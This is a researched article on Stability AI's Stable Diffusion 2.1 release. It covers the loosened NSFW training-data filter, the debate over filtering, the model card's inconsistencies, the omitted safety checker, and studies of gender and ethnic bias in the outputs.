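# The Stable Diffusion 2.1 Model Card and Its Relaxed NSFW Filter (December 2022)

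## Why did users object to Stable Diffusion 2.0?

On 7 December 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.1, which generates images from written descriptions called prompts. It was a quick correction of version 2.0, which had come out two weeks earlier and annoyed many users. Stability AI had used a strict filter on 2.0's training images to remove NSFW content ("not safe for work", which here means nude, sexual or pornographic images). It loosened the filter for 2.1 in response to users' complaints, though the filter was to blame for only some of them.

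The first Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, Patrick Esser of Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich led the work, and the model ran on consumer graphics cards with less than 10 gigabytes of memory. Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, thought it much like OpenAI's DALL-E except that anybody could have the entire model. Its weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine what the model can draw, were open, so people could download them, run them at home and change them. The usual way to change them is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new or differently chosen images.

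Openness also gave users control over the safeguards. The August package included a classifier that screened the output for undesirable images, but Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* noted that users could easily adjust its settings. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 is an all-around improved version* described the choice as one between a paid online service with content filters and a free download without restrictions.

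The training images came from LAION-5B, a public index of 5.85 billion captioned web images compiled by the German non-profit LAION. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) explain in *LAION-5B* that they left potentially offensive images in the index but gave each image an NSFW score between 0 and 1, and flagged about 3% as NSFW. They let developers decide which images to leave out when training a model, and encouraged them to state that decision in the model card, the document published with a model that describes its training, intended uses and known limits.

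### The release of 24 November

Stable Diffusion uses a text encoder to turn the prompt into numbers. A second network starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by those numbers, until a picture remains. Version 2.0 introduced a new text encoder and a new selection of pictures to train the second network.

Stable Diffusion 2.0 replaced OpenAI's CLIP text encoder with OpenCLIP, which LAION had developed with Stability AI's support. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* credited the new encoder with much better images. The new models could produce images at 768 by 768 pixels as well as 512 by 512, and companion models could enlarge images, repaint parts of them, or redraw a scene while preserving its depth. For training images, Stability AI used a subset of LAION-5B chosen for visual appeal and removed adult content with LAION's NSFW filter. A model card for the 2.0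 family on Azure AI gives the filter's cut-off as a score of 0.1 and calls it "conservative".

The Verge's *Stable Diffusion made copying artists and generating porn harder* reported on the day of the release that users were saying the company had "nerfed" the model, gamers' slang for deliberately weakening something. Some users praised the depth feature, and one found 2.0 better at interpreting prompts and making coherent photographic images. But The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted* listed "a step back" and "a regression" among the milder verdicts on the model's Reddit forum.

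### Which complaints the filter explains

The loss of nudity was deliberate. Stability AI had removed such images from the training data and said it did so to limit what the model could produce.

The filter also made images of people worse in general, clothed or not, which nobody had wanted. One user quoted by Creative Bloq (2022) said that the filter was "triggered by every other classical painting". Another argued that a better design could not make up for the loss of so many good images, because a model cannot draw what was missing from its training data. The first remark is an exaggeration and the second overstates how much was missing, but Stability AI soon conceded the main point of both. It acknowledged in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that the filter had sharply reduced the number of people in the dataset, so users had to work harder to get comparable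 pictures of them.

Users also complained that photorealistic pictures of celebrities had become harder to make. The loudest complaint was about artists, especially Greg Rutkowski, a Polish digital painter of fantasy landscapes who has illustrated for Dungeons & Dragons and Magic: The Gathering. Users had discovered that adding his name to almost any prompt made the picture look more accomplished. Hyperallergic's *He's Bigger Than Picasso on AI Platforms, and He Hates It* cites a count of 93,000 Stable Diffusion prompts containing his name, roughly ten times the figure for Picasso or van Gogh. He had never agreed to this and had objected publicly. In version 2.0, using his name no longer produced pictures that looked much like his.

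Many users assumed that Stability AI had deleted the work of artists who might sue. Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, denied it. "There has been no specific filtering of artists here," he told The Verge. He attributed the change to the new text encoder.

His explanation depends on how such an encoder learns. Its developers train it beforehand on pictures and their captions, so that each caption receives numbers similar to its picture's. A name that often appears with a recognisable style gets numbers that represent that style, while a rare name gets numbers that convey very little. The image network receives only these numbers, so an artist's name can stop producing the artist's style even if the paintings remain among the network's training pictures. According to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*, Mostaque wrote on the chat platform Discord that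 OpenAI's training set had "loads of celebrities and artists", whereas LAION's did not.

Outsiders could check only the half of that comparison about LAION because, as Schuhmann and colleagues point out, OpenAI published CLIP but not the 400 million image-text pairs used to train it. The claim about LAION cannot be literally true. Stability AI had trained the first Stable Diffusion on pictures from the same index, and that model imitated Rutkowski well enough to make him famous for being imitated, so the index must have included his work with captions that connected it to him. More plausibly, LAION's captions name artists less often, or less consistently, than OpenAI's did.

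The Algorithmic Bridge gave a different explanation, stating that Stability AI had removed most celebrity images and had deleted modern artists' names from the labels while keeping their pictures. It offered no evidence, and the undisputed change of encoder would by itself produce the same effect. That change does not rule out a legal motive, since a company can choose an encoder partly because it handles names poorly. When The Verge asked Mostaque whether fear of lawsuits had prompted the changes, he did not answer. In *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology*, an article for Fortune, Meyer (2022) accepted the technical distinction between filter and encoder but still called a legal motive "a reasonable assumption". Mostaque's stated reason for the switch was that an encoder with public training data allowed better control and might later let artists opt out.

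The effects of the filter and the new text encoder are probably harder to separate than Mostaque suggested. A filter that removes pictures of people will also remove some pictures of celebrities. For 2.1, Stability AI kept OpenCLIP but relaxed the filter and trained the model further, and it announced that many of the old prompts worked again. The filter may therefore have caused some of the losses users noticed in November. The artists' names are the strongest evidence that the encoder was also responsible, because there is no obvious reason a nudity filter would single out a painter of dragons and castles.

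### Children or sexual content

Mostaque defended the filter on Discord, writing that an open model could not contain both children and NSFW material, "so get rid of the kids or get rid of the nsfw".

The argument starts from the ability of these models to combine things that appear only separately in their training data. A model can generate an astronaut on a pink horse without training on a photograph of one, and Stability AI's *Implications of AI for the Creative Process* (2023), a statement to the US Congress, used such a picture as its illustration. Removing images of child abuse from the training data is therefore not enough, because a model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult pornography might combine the two.

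A company that runs its model on its own servers can refuse prompts and check images before delivering them. One reader of The Algorithmic Bridge contrasted Stability AI with Midjourney, a closed competitor, which could train on NSFW images because it screened users' requests. Stability AI could not screen what people did with the model on their own computers, so it had to filter the training data, which reduced image quality more than screening would have.

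*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev et al., 2025) later set out the same reasoning formally. To prevent a model from combining two concepts, a developer must filter out at least one of them. The 2025 study removed children, because "child" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct". Stability AI removed sexual content instead, which seems sensible for a general-purpose tool. A model trained without children would be poor at picture books and family scenes, and the study's filtered models even had trouble with playgrounds. Sexual images, at about 3% of LAION-5B, must have seemed the smaller loss. But sexual content is hard to define, and a cautious classifier discarded portraits and paintings along with the pornography.

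Critics mostly objected to the company making the decision at all, rather than engaging with this argument. One Reddit user called the removal "censorship", contrary to the spirit of open source, and wanted the choice left to the end user. A moderator of Unstable Diffusion, a Discord community devoted to generating pornography, argued that nothing stops an artist's brush from painting a particular subject, and that the new tools should be no different. The comparison leaves out Mostaque's worry that the model, unlike a brush, supplies the skill. Other critics of Stability AI thought it had been far too permissive from the beginning. Casper, Christoffersen and Yew, in *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat*, warned that people could use Stable Diffusion almost effortlessly to make sexual images of specific individuals for blackmail or harassment.

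Mostaque responded to the charge of censorship by saying that no critic had given a comprehensible reason for publishing a model with both kinds of image in it, and that users could restore anything they missed by fine-tuning. He compared the model to a pizza base on which people put their own toppings, and added that it is much easier to add material to a trained model than to remove it.

### Can users have it back?

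The second reply was a fair answer to the artists' fans and to adults who wanted nudes, since people did put things back. Harrison Dupré describes in *Guy Puts Artist Back Into AI System* how somebody later built a generator specifically for Rutkowski's style, against his express wishes.

The reply that users can restore sexual content through fine-tuning fits awkwardly with the case for filtering. Stability AI removed this content so that an open model could not combine it with children. A model fine-tuned to restore it would contain both, and the company would have no more control over that model than it had over version 1. Easier fine-tuning therefore better answers the complaint about censorship but reduces the protection the filter gives.

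Later research by Creţu and colleagues tested filtering children out of training data, using a harmless stand-in for the abusive content. They concluded that such filtering does not protect models with open weights, because fine-tuning can bring a concept back even when the filter has removed every example of it. They did not test removing sexual content, but the result depends on users having access to the weights, which Stability AI's users also had.

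A narrower version of Mostaque's argument still has some merit. Stability AI could decline to release a finished model containing both components, so that misuse would take deliberate extra work by somebody else. People disagreed at the time about how much work. A reader of The Algorithmic Bridge thought that only companies could afford to train NSFW material back in, while a Reddit user told others not to panic, since it would happen soon and the older versions could do it anyway. The filter indeed had no effect on the copies of version 1 that people already had.

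Unstable Diffusion began this work at once. The group was already receiving more than $2,500 a month from supporters, according to TechCrunch's *Meet Unstable Diffusion, the group trying to monetize AI porn generators*, and its volunteers were assembling pornographic datasets for fine-tuning. In December it sought $25,000 on Kickstarter, complaining that Stability AI had bowed to investors and released a "heavily neutered" model. Yet its ethics guidelines, quoted in Kotaku's *Kickstarter Suspends AI-Generated Image (Well, Porn) Project [Update]*, promised to exclude all children from its datasets to prevent abuse. Some of Stability AI's angriest opponents thus accepted Mostaque's premise that an open model should not include both children and pornography, but they chose to exclude children. If the group released its weights, as it said it would, the finding about restored concepts would apply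 directly to its model.

Kickstarter stopped Unstable Diffusion's campaign after 867 people had pledged more than $56,000, and the backers got their money back, according to a TechCrunch report on cur.at. In *Our Current Thinking on the Use of AI-Generated Image Software*, Kickstarter cited concerns about artists whose work ends up in training data without their consent, and about projects that exploit a community or put people at risk. Unstable Diffusion moved its fundraising to its own website and soon raised another $15,000.

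## What changed in the filter, and how did Stability AI explain it?

LAION had already given every image in its index an NSFW score, and Stability AI left images that scored above a cut-off out of training. To put the missing images back, the company only had to raise the cut-off, whereas Unstable Diffusion's volunteers had to collect their own pictures. The cut-off was 0.1 for version 2.0 and 0.98 for the last and longest part of the extra training that produced 2.1.

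### How an image gets its score

The classifier that produces the scores has two parts. The first is OpenAI's CLIP, whose text half was the text encoder in the first Stable Diffusion. Its image half turns a picture into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents what the picture shows, so that similar pictures get similar lists. The second part is a small neural network that turns this list into one number between 0 (safe) and 1 (unsafe). Schuhmann and colleagues published that number for each image as "punsafe", which they defined as the probability that the image is unsafe.

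LAION built its own classifier because it wanted all its tools to be open source. According to the *Appendix (LAION-5B)* to the dataset paper, the team gathered training examples by searching an older LAION dataset for pictures close to keywords in five categories: "neutral", "drawing", "porn", "hentai" (sexual drawings in the style of Japanese comics) and "sexy". They treated the last three as unsafe. Their first classifier, trained on about 682,000 pictures, caught 96.45% of the unsafe images in a test but wrongly flagged 7.96% of the harmless ones. They then switched to the design based on CLIP.

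If the categories stayed the same, as seems likely, the classifier was meant to detect more than nudity. A high score for a swimsuit photograph could then be correct by LAION's standard, even if a user who wanted beach scenes would consider it a false positive (a harmless image marked as unsafe).

Four invented pictures illustrate what the new cut-off did:

| Invented picture | Score | Cut-off of 0.1 | Cut-off of 0.98 |
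|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain lake | 0.05 | kept | kept |
| Portrait of a woman in a summer dress | 0.4 | left out | kept |
| Lingerie advertisement | 0.95 | left out | kept |
| Explicit pornography | 0.99 | left out | left out |

Both the old and new filters keep the lake and remove the pornography. Hardly anyone would object to letting the portrait back in. The lingerie advertisement is harder to classify, since one person might call it adult content and another a false positive.

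### Where LAION drew the line

Schuhmann and colleagues counted an image as unsafe if it scored above 0.5, and noted that other thresholds would strike a different balance between precision and recall. A low threshold catches nearly all the sexual images but also discards many harmless ones, and raising it keeps more of the harmless images but lets more sexual ones through. Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, in *Into the LAION's Den*, an audit of two LAION datasets, took 0.5 as LAION's recommended threshold and called even that conservative. Compared with a threshold of 0.5, Stability AI's filter went from very strict to very lenient in one step.

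The classifier was right about 96.1% of the 3,000 hand-labelled images in LAION's test set. But LAION had balanced that set, whereas only about 3% of the images in the index scored as unsafe. When nearly all the images are harmless, even a small error rate can discard many of them. Wrongly flagging 1% of the 2.3 billion images with English captions, for example, would discard 23 million. A single accuracy figure also doesn't show whether the classifier's mistakes are mostly harmless images it flags or unsafe ones it misses. Birhane and colleagues criticised using accuracy as the only measure of such filters, and wanted dataset publishers to describe what kind of content each threshold removes.

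Schuhmann and colleagues at LAION warned developers against relying on the NSFW tags to create a truly safe, "production-ready" dataset. In *NSFW Classifier*, NVIDIA, which includes the same classifier in its data-filtering software, advises users to look through a sample of scores before choosing a threshold. Stability AI may well have done this before settling on 0.98, but it did not publish any findings.

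### Whose pictures did the old filter remove?

The best evidence on false positives came later, in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (2024). Leu, Nakashima and Garcia ran LAION's classifier on photographs they considered harmless, using a cut-off of 0.7. It flagged one of the 11,685 photographs without people.

The classifier flagged pictures of women far more often than pictures of men. In a set that Google had collected from the web, it flagged 18.5% of the images of women and 0.7% of the images of men. In MSCOCO, a Microsoft collection of everyday scenes, the figures were 5.1% and 0.8%. Most of the women were doing ordinary things such as eating, playing sport or posing for a camera. The researchers covered random parts of the flagged pictures to find out which parts raised the score, and it was usually the face. In one picture the score depended on a woman's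 face, although a man beside her was showing much more skin. In the Google set, the classifier also flagged 12.3% of the pictures of people aged 15 to 29 but none of the pictures of people over 64.

A lower cut-off removes every image that a higher one does and can remove more, so the version 2.0 filter, set at 0.1, would have discarded at least these shares of the same pictures, and probably a good deal more. The average score was also higher for the people in Google's set (0.106) than for pictures without people (0.001), though a minority of very high scores accounts for much of the higher average.

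A weakness of the audit is that the researchers assumed every picture in these sets was harmless, yet they mention that some of the flagged ones had a more sexual tone. The classifier may therefore have been right about part of the 18.5%. That explanation works less well for the everyday scenes in MSCOCO, where the gap between women and men is smaller but still large. Stability AI complained that its old filter had removed too many "people", and the audit suggests that these were mostly women, and more often young than old.

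### A short retraining

Stability AI continued training the finished 2.0 models with the new cut-off instead of starting from scratch. It recorded the length of each stage in steps, where a step is one update of the model's parameters on one batch of images. The batches for 2.0 contained 2,048 images. The figures below come from Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2-1 Model Card* and from Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card*, which accompanies a conversion of the smaller model for Apple computers.

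| Model | Started from | Training steps | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0-base (512 pixels) | nothing | 550,000 at 256 pixels, then 850,000 at 512 | 0.1 |
| 2.0 (768 pixels) | 2.0-base | 150,000, then 140,000 at 768 pixels | 0.1 |
| 2.1-base (512 pixels) | 2.0-base | 220,000 | 0.98 |
| 2.1 (768 pixels) | 2.0 | 55,000, then 155,000 | 0.1, then 0.98 |

The 55,000 steps at the old cut-off suggest that the company began improving the larger model before it decided to loosen the filter.

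Training at the 0.98 cut-off was brief compared with the earlier training. Stability AI had trained 2.0-base for 1.4 million steps. The 155,000 steps at the new cut-off make up about 8% of the larger 2.1 model's total training, and the 220,000 steps for 2.1-base make up about 14% of its total.

A small amount of extra training could restore the model's ability to draw people because it did not have to learn this from scratch. The strict filter had removed some images of people but left plenty, and the model had already learned from these and other images how light falls, how cloth folds and where a head sits on the shoulders. The text encoder stayed fixed, so a word such as "swimsuit" produced the same numbers in 2.1 as in 2.0. Only the image network had to learn more about the pictures that go with those numbers.

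There was a precedent with OpenAI's earlier image generator, GLIDE. Schuhmann and colleagues mention that the developer Clay Mullis got it to produce people again by fine-tuning it on parts of LAION's English-language data.

Even a rare kind of picture appears often in a training run this long. If the batch size stayed at 2,048, the last stage of training for the larger 2.1 model used about 317 million images, counting repeats. If the readmitted pictures made up only 1% of those images, the model would still have trained on such pictures more than three million times. The same is true of pictures that Stability AI did not particularly want back, such as lingerie advertisements, which fine-tuning restores as easily as portraits.

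### How many pictures came back?

Stability AI did not publish the number of training images with scores between 0.1 and 0.98. To work it out, an outsider would have to count them in the subset of LAION-5B that the company's DeepFloyd team had selected for training.

According to LAION's statistics, 2.9% of the images with English captions, or about 67 million, scored above 0.5. Images with English captions supplied most of the training data. For training at 512 pixels, Stability AI used only images of at least that size, and the English set had about 488 million of those. If the same proportion of them scored above 0.5, that would be about 14 million images, with fewer between 0.5 and 0.98. Stability AI also required a minimum score for visual appeal, which would have reduced the number further.

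This leaves out the images between 0.1 and 0.5, for which LAION gave no count. There may have been far more of them. If the old filter cut the number of people as sharply as Stability AI later said, the 3% of images above 0.5 probably don't account for the whole loss.

In August 2022, Andy Baio looked at the NSFW scores of about 12 million of the images used to train the first Stable Diffusion. 80 Level's *Exploring the Images Used to Train Stable Diffusion’s AI* quotes his findings. Only 222 images, about 0.002%, scored exactly 1, and he described those as "definitely porn". He found surprisingly little below that score, and even images that scored 0.9999 rarely contained nudity.

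Taken at face value, this strongly supports the new cut-off. Nearly all the images Stability AI readmitted would have been free of nudity, and a filter set at 0.98 would still have removed pictures of clothed people.

But Baio's sample was a different subset from the one used to train 2.1. Willison (2022), in *Exploring the training data behind Stable Diffusion*, explains that he and Baio used the 12,096,835 images that LAION's software had rated 6 or higher for visual appeal. For the 2.x models, Stability AI accepted images rated 4.5 or higher. Baio suspected that selecting for visual appeal had removed a lot of NSFW material. If he was right, Stability AI's broader selection probably contained more of it. He also gave a count only for images with an NSFW score of exactly 1, which doesn't show how many scored above 0.98, and his remark about lower scores was an impression from browsing.

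His impression casts doubt on the name "punsafe". If the score were the probability of nudity, nearly every picture scored at 0.9999 would have shown some. Either the classifier was much too confident, or it treated many clothed pictures as unsafe because LAION had trained it to flag "sexy" ones. In both cases, a score of 0.95 is a poor measure of how explicit an image is. Finding out what 2.1 learned from would require looking at the readmitted pictures.

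### "We listened to our users"

Stability AI announced the new model on 7 December with a blog post whose first sample image was a portrait of a blonde woman, the kind of picture that users had complained about. The company acknowledged the loss of people and wrote that the dataset for 2.0 had greatly improved buildings, interiors, wildlife and landscapes. "We listened to our users and adjusted the filters," it said. The new filter "still stripped out adult content but was less aggressive", and so produced fewer false positives. The company called the result "the best of both worlds" and said the model was better at anatomy, hands and art styles.

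Stability AI gave developers a slightly different explanation. In its release notes on the code-sharing site GitHub, *Stable Diffusion Version 2* (2022), it attributed the looser filter to "examining the assumptions made in 2.0" and to a consultation with LAION-5B's author. It did not say what the assumptions were or which of the paper's many authors it had consulted. The company later cut this explanation from the notes, perhaps only to tidy them up.

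The two accounts are compatible. Complaints could have prompted the review, and someone who knew the classifier could have pointed out that 0.1 was far below the threshold LAION itself used.

The claim about missing people is believable, given what Leu and colleagues found. Stability AI did listen, as it claimed, to the users who wanted better portraits, but less to those who had objected to any filter at all. It is harder to judge whether the new filter "still stripped out adult content".

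There is a decent case that raising the cut-off reduced false positives. A higher cut-off cannot create new ones, and the audit shows that even at 0.7 the classifier would have discarded many ordinary pictures of women. To get those back, Stability AI needed a cut-off well above LAION's 0.5. The filter still removed the images with the highest scores, which in Baio's sample were the pornographic ones. If the same was true of the company's own data, a cut-off of 0.98 removed what most people would call adult content and little else.

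The wording was still generous to Stability AI, because it mentioned only the benefit of a higher cut-off, which lets through more sexual images as well as more harmless ones. Images scoring between 0.5 and 0.98, all unsafe by LAION's standard, became eligible for training again. "Adjusted" is a mild word for moving a cut-off across almost the entire scale. Stability AI was more careful on GitHub, where it referred to efforts "to reduce the inclusion of explicit pornographic material", a weaker claim than removing it, and advised against using the models in products without further safety measures.

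Stability AI's announcement described the direction of the change correctly but gave neither the old threshold nor the new one. The numbers were in the model cards, which the post linked to, but most readers probably didn't follow the link, and someone who read only the announcement could easily have imagined a move from 0.1 to 0.3.

Stability AI also did not return to Mostaque's child-safety argument for the strict filter, and discussed that filter only as a cause of poor pictures of people. The child-safety argument depended on keeping sexual images out, because the filter removed few pictures of children. In the audit by Leu and colleagues, the classifier flagged only 1.2% of them. Stability AI could have argued that a cut-off of 0.98 was still strict enough to protect children, or admitted that it had accepted some additional risk to get better portraits.

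## What did the model card say about misuse and bias?

Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser, who had led the work on the first Stable Diffusion, wrote the model cards that recorded the new cut-off with David Ha. Stability AI has since taken down the card for the larger 2.1 model, so its text survives only in copies. A Hugging Face user duplicated the fullest copy from Stability AI's page, and it is within about 100 bytes of the original file's length. Copies of the 2.1-base card also survive, including the Hugging Face version for Apple computers.

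### What counted as misuse

Rombach, Esser and Ha wrote that the model was for "research purposes only". They defined misuse as generating content that is "cruel to individuals". Their examples were demeaning portrayals of people or their cultures, discriminatory stereotypes, impersonating people without their consent, "sexual content without consent of the people who might see it", disinformation, extreme violence and gore, and sharing copyrighted material, or altered versions of it, against its terms of use. They also advised against using the model to depict real people or events accurately, because they had not trained it for that.

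The example about sexual content covers harm to the viewer, such as someone who receives an explicit picture unasked, but not harm to the person in the picture. A fake nude of a real woman, shared among people who want to see it, would fall under impersonation or demeaning portrayals. Casper and colleagues had warned about this abuse in the first Stable Diffusion. The list does not include explicit pictures of imaginary adults made for willing viewers.

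According to the card, the misuse list came from the card for DALL-E Mini, a small open image generator, had already been used for version 1, and "applies in the same way" to version 2. The same rules do apply, since impersonating someone is wrong with any tool. But the newer model was much better at producing realistic images, and a fake does more damage when people can mistake it for a photograph. *Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2023) compared 26 image generators, partly on how closely their pictures resembled real photographs. On that measure, 2.1-base had a 76% chance of beating another model picked at random, against 28% for DALL-E Mini.

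The card also listed seven limitations, most of them technical. The model could not write legible text, had trouble with prompts such as a red cube on a blue sphere, worked less well in languages other than English, and might not draw faces and people properly. The last was that LAION-5B contained adult, violent and sexual content, which the developers had filtered to "partially mitigate" the problem.

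The model card inferred bias from the training data. Because the captions were mainly in English, it said that communities using other languages were probably under-represented and that "white and western cultures are often set as the default". It warned that Stable Diffusion 2 "mirrors and exacerbates biases" so strongly that viewers should take care whatever the prompt. The card included no measurements of bias, and its only test results concerned image quality.

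### What changed from the 2.0 card

The text on misuse and bias changed very little for 2.1. The misuse list and limitations are word for word the same as in Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card*, which accompanied 2.0-base.

| Part of the card | 2.0-base | 2.1-base | 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off in the opening | 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.1, then 0.98 |
| Cut-off under "Training Data" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
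| Misuse list | eight examples | identical | identical |
| Limitations | seven | identical | identical |
| Bias statement | has a typo, "vw" | identical, with the typo | typo gone |
| Models in the checkpoint list | 2.0 | 2.0 and 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Emissions estimate | headed "v1" | headed "v1" | headed "v1" |

The typo suggests that somebody copied the old card and rewrote the opening. Even the warning about faces and people stayed the same, although Stability AI had released 2.1 largely to improve how the model rendered them.

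The Stable Diffusion 2.1 model card added no risks to reflect the looser filter. This omission is somewhat excusable in the misuse list, which was general enough to cover a model trained on more sexual images. It is harder to defend in the limitations, which describe the model itself, because the model had changed. Developers could have learned from one added sentence that 2.1 had trained on images the earlier filter removed and might produce sexual content more readily.

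### Two cut-offs in one card

The opening of the 2.1 card gave 0.98 as the NSFW filter's cut-off for the last 155,000 training steps. The "Training Data" section still said the data had been filtered at 0.1, which it called "conservative". Most of the training did use this stricter filter, but anyone who read only that section would conclude that all of it did.

The limitations section made this mistake more likely by referring readers to the training section for details of the filter. Searching the page might not have helped, because the model card spells the score's name "punsafe" in the opening and "p_unsafe" under "Training Data". A search for the second spelling finds only the old number.

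Other parts were out of date too. The larger model's card listed only the 2.0 checkpoints, or sets of weights. Its emissions estimate of 15,000 kilograms of carbon dioxide appeared under a heading for Stable Diffusion v1. The same figure appears in the 2.0 card, so it cannot include the extra training for 2.1.

On 16 January 2023, a user proposed deleting the passage with the 0.1 figure, which would have removed the contradiction (Dixonbuttsdrivemenuts, 2023, *Update README.md*). The user gave no reason, and more than a year later nobody had replied. The edit was not very good, because it would have left the heading "Training Data" with nothing under it, according to Hugging Face's record of the changes. The passage needed a second number instead.

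Stability AI never adopted the correction. Protect AI's *stabilityai / stable-diffusion-2-1* (2024) lists all 19 changes to the model's files, and this one is not among them. A maintainer did accept a smaller correction, strugglerbk's *Fixed typo in README* (2022), the day after it was submitted. The 0.1 passage looks more like neglect than concealment, since the new cut-off appears at the top of the page.

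### The missing Safety Checker

The first Stable Diffusion came with a classifier that screened finished pictures. In *Add safety module functionality to readme*, natolambert wrote in a section for the version 1 card that people should use the model with this "Safety Checker", which is part of Diffusers, Hugging Face's software for running image generators. The checker turns each picture into an embedding and compares it with a fixed list of NSFW concepts, each with a weight that the developers set by hand. The developers kept the concepts secret to make it harder to work out how to get around the filter.

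The 2.x cards have no such section, and 2.1 came without a checker. The file list in Stability AI's *stable-diffusion-2-1* has folders for the text encoder, the image network and the other components, but none for a safety checker. The omission began with 2.0 and was deliberate. Protect AI lists a change to 2.0-base titled "disable safety checker". On the day 2.0 was released, *Make sure warning is not displayed for safety checker* (patrickvonplaten, 2022) also stopped the software from displaying a warning about the checker. Azure AI tells customers that a related 2.0 model, which repaints parts of pictures, does not check its output for NSFW content, and strongly recommends a separate filter.

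There is one piece of contrary evidence. Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, reported that while testing version 2.1 they received black squares in place of some pictures and a message about possible NSFW content, which is what happens when a checker is running. They had written their own code and may have added one. They also wrote that the model used the text encoder from version 1, which 2.1 does not use, so they may have tested an older model without realising it. The file list is better evidence of what Stability AI released.

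Leaving out the output checker made some sense for 2.0, because a model trained on very few sexual images needs one less. For 2.1, Stability AI loosened the filter on the training data without bringing the checker back. The practical loss was limited, since anyone who wanted explicit pictures could have switched the checker off. It would mainly have helped people who got such pictures without wanting them, the situation described in the misuse list's example about sexual content.

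### "Research purposes only"

The Stable Diffusion 2.1 model card restricted the model to research, but its acceptable "research areas and tasks" included making artworks, design, and "educational or creative tools", which cover much of what ordinary customers wanted from an image generator.

The model card's restriction to research use conflicted with the licence. Stability AI released 2.1 under the CreativeML Open RAIL++-M licence, which allows commercial use but prohibits a list of harmful uses, such as exploiting children or harassing people. Anyone who passes the model on has to impose the same prohibitions. The licence is the binding document, so the research restriction was in effect advice, and a business could legally sell a product based on the model.

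Stability AI also treated its models as more than research tools. Weights & Biases' *Stable Diffusion 2.1* reported that the company updated DreamStudio, its paid online image service, on release day to accompany the new model. Microsoft's *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*, an entry in its model catalogue for business customers, repeats the research restriction and the misuse list. The same page advertises a method for fine-tuning the model on five to ten pictures of a subject, which makes it easier to impersonate someone.

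The "research only" restriction is compatible with the paid service if it applied only to the bare weights, and a finished product needed additional safeguards. Stability AI advised on GitHub against using the models in products without further safety measures, which supports that reading. The card would have been much clearer if it had included this advice.

### Was the bias statement right?

*Stable Bias*, by Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, tested DALL-E 2, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Stable Diffusion 2, the version before the looser filter. It prompted each model for a "photo portrait" of people in 146 occupations and compared the results with US labour statistics.

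The people in generated images have no actual gender or ethnicity to look up, so the researchers used an indirect measure. They generated 2,040 pictures from prompts that combined words for gender and ethnicity, and sorted them by computer into 24 groups based on appearance. Then they counted how many of the occupational portraits resembled the groups in which prompts with the word "woman" were prominent, and did the same for "Black". The table divides the occupations into fifths by how many women work in them.

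| Occupations | Women in the US workforce | "Woman" groups, version 1.4 | "Woman" groups, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest women | 7.5% | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Second fifth | 26.5% | 15.2% | 14.9% |
| Middle fifth | 47.1% | 32.2% | 23.1% |
| Fourth fifth | 68.4% | 54.3% | 46.3% |
| Most women | 86.8% | 83.0% | 78.3% |

The model card's phrase "mirrors and exacerbates" describes two results for Version 2 well. The model reproduced the order of the occupations but exaggerated the shortage of women, most of all where men and women work in nearly equal numbers. It also under-represented Black people in the occupations where they are most common, where they made up 22.1% of workers but only 16.1% of portraits.

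Version 2 did worse than version 1.4 on women in all five groups. The strict filter may be one reason, since Leu and colleagues found that its classifier was biased against pictures of women. Luccioni and colleagues mention that OpenAI ran into a similar problem when it filtered explicit images out of DALL-E 2's training data. The change of text encoder is another possible cause.

The benchmark by Lee and colleagues suggests that 2.1 had more gender bias than 2.0. If the filter was responsible for the bias, loosening it should have made 2.1 less biased. They used prompts about occupations and personal traits, among others, and had software estimate the gender and skin tone of the people in the pictures. On gender, 2.0-base had a 66% chance of being less biased than a randomly chosen competitor, and 2.1-base had a 36% chance. On skin tone, both scored 64%.

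This comparison isolates the retraining fairly well, because 2.1-base is 2.0-base with more training at the new cut-off. But the scores are rankings, so if many models are about equally biased, a small change can move one past several others. *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) found the same pattern of gender bias in versions 1.4, 2.0-base and 2.1-base, and traced it to the text encoder's output, which the image filter does not affect. Relaxing the filter may have made gender bias somewhat worse, and there is no sign that it reduced it.

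Ghosh and Caliskan tested the claim about western cultures most directly, though it is unclear which version they used. They generated 50 pictures of "a person" and compared them with pictures of people from each continent, on a scale where higher numbers mean greater similarity. The pictures of "a person" scored 0.71 for Europe and 0.68 for North America, but only a little over 0.4 for Africa and Asia. The default person was light-skinned, which matches the model card's warning.

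The same study found a bias that the model card had not mentioned. Its prompts asked only for a front-facing photo, yet the pictures of Latin American women often emphasised breasts and hips, while those of American and European women were mostly headshots. A detector of sexually suggestive images gave pictures of women from Venezuela an average score of 0.77, compared with 0.16 for women from the United Kingdom. The detector may itself be biased, though the researchers also checked the pictures by eye. They tested only one version of the model, so they could not tell whether the filter made any difference. Still, readmitting sexual images to the training data seems more likely to worsen this bias than any other in these studies.

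## What did tests and users find after the release?

Stable Diffusion 2.1 produced less nudity than version 1 and probably more than 2.0, though the most direct comparison of 2.0 and 2.1 showed almost no difference. Most of the researchers behind these results were testing their own methods of suppressing nudity and included the official models for comparison. They also counted different things as nudity, which partly explains why their results differ.

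### What the strict filter achieved

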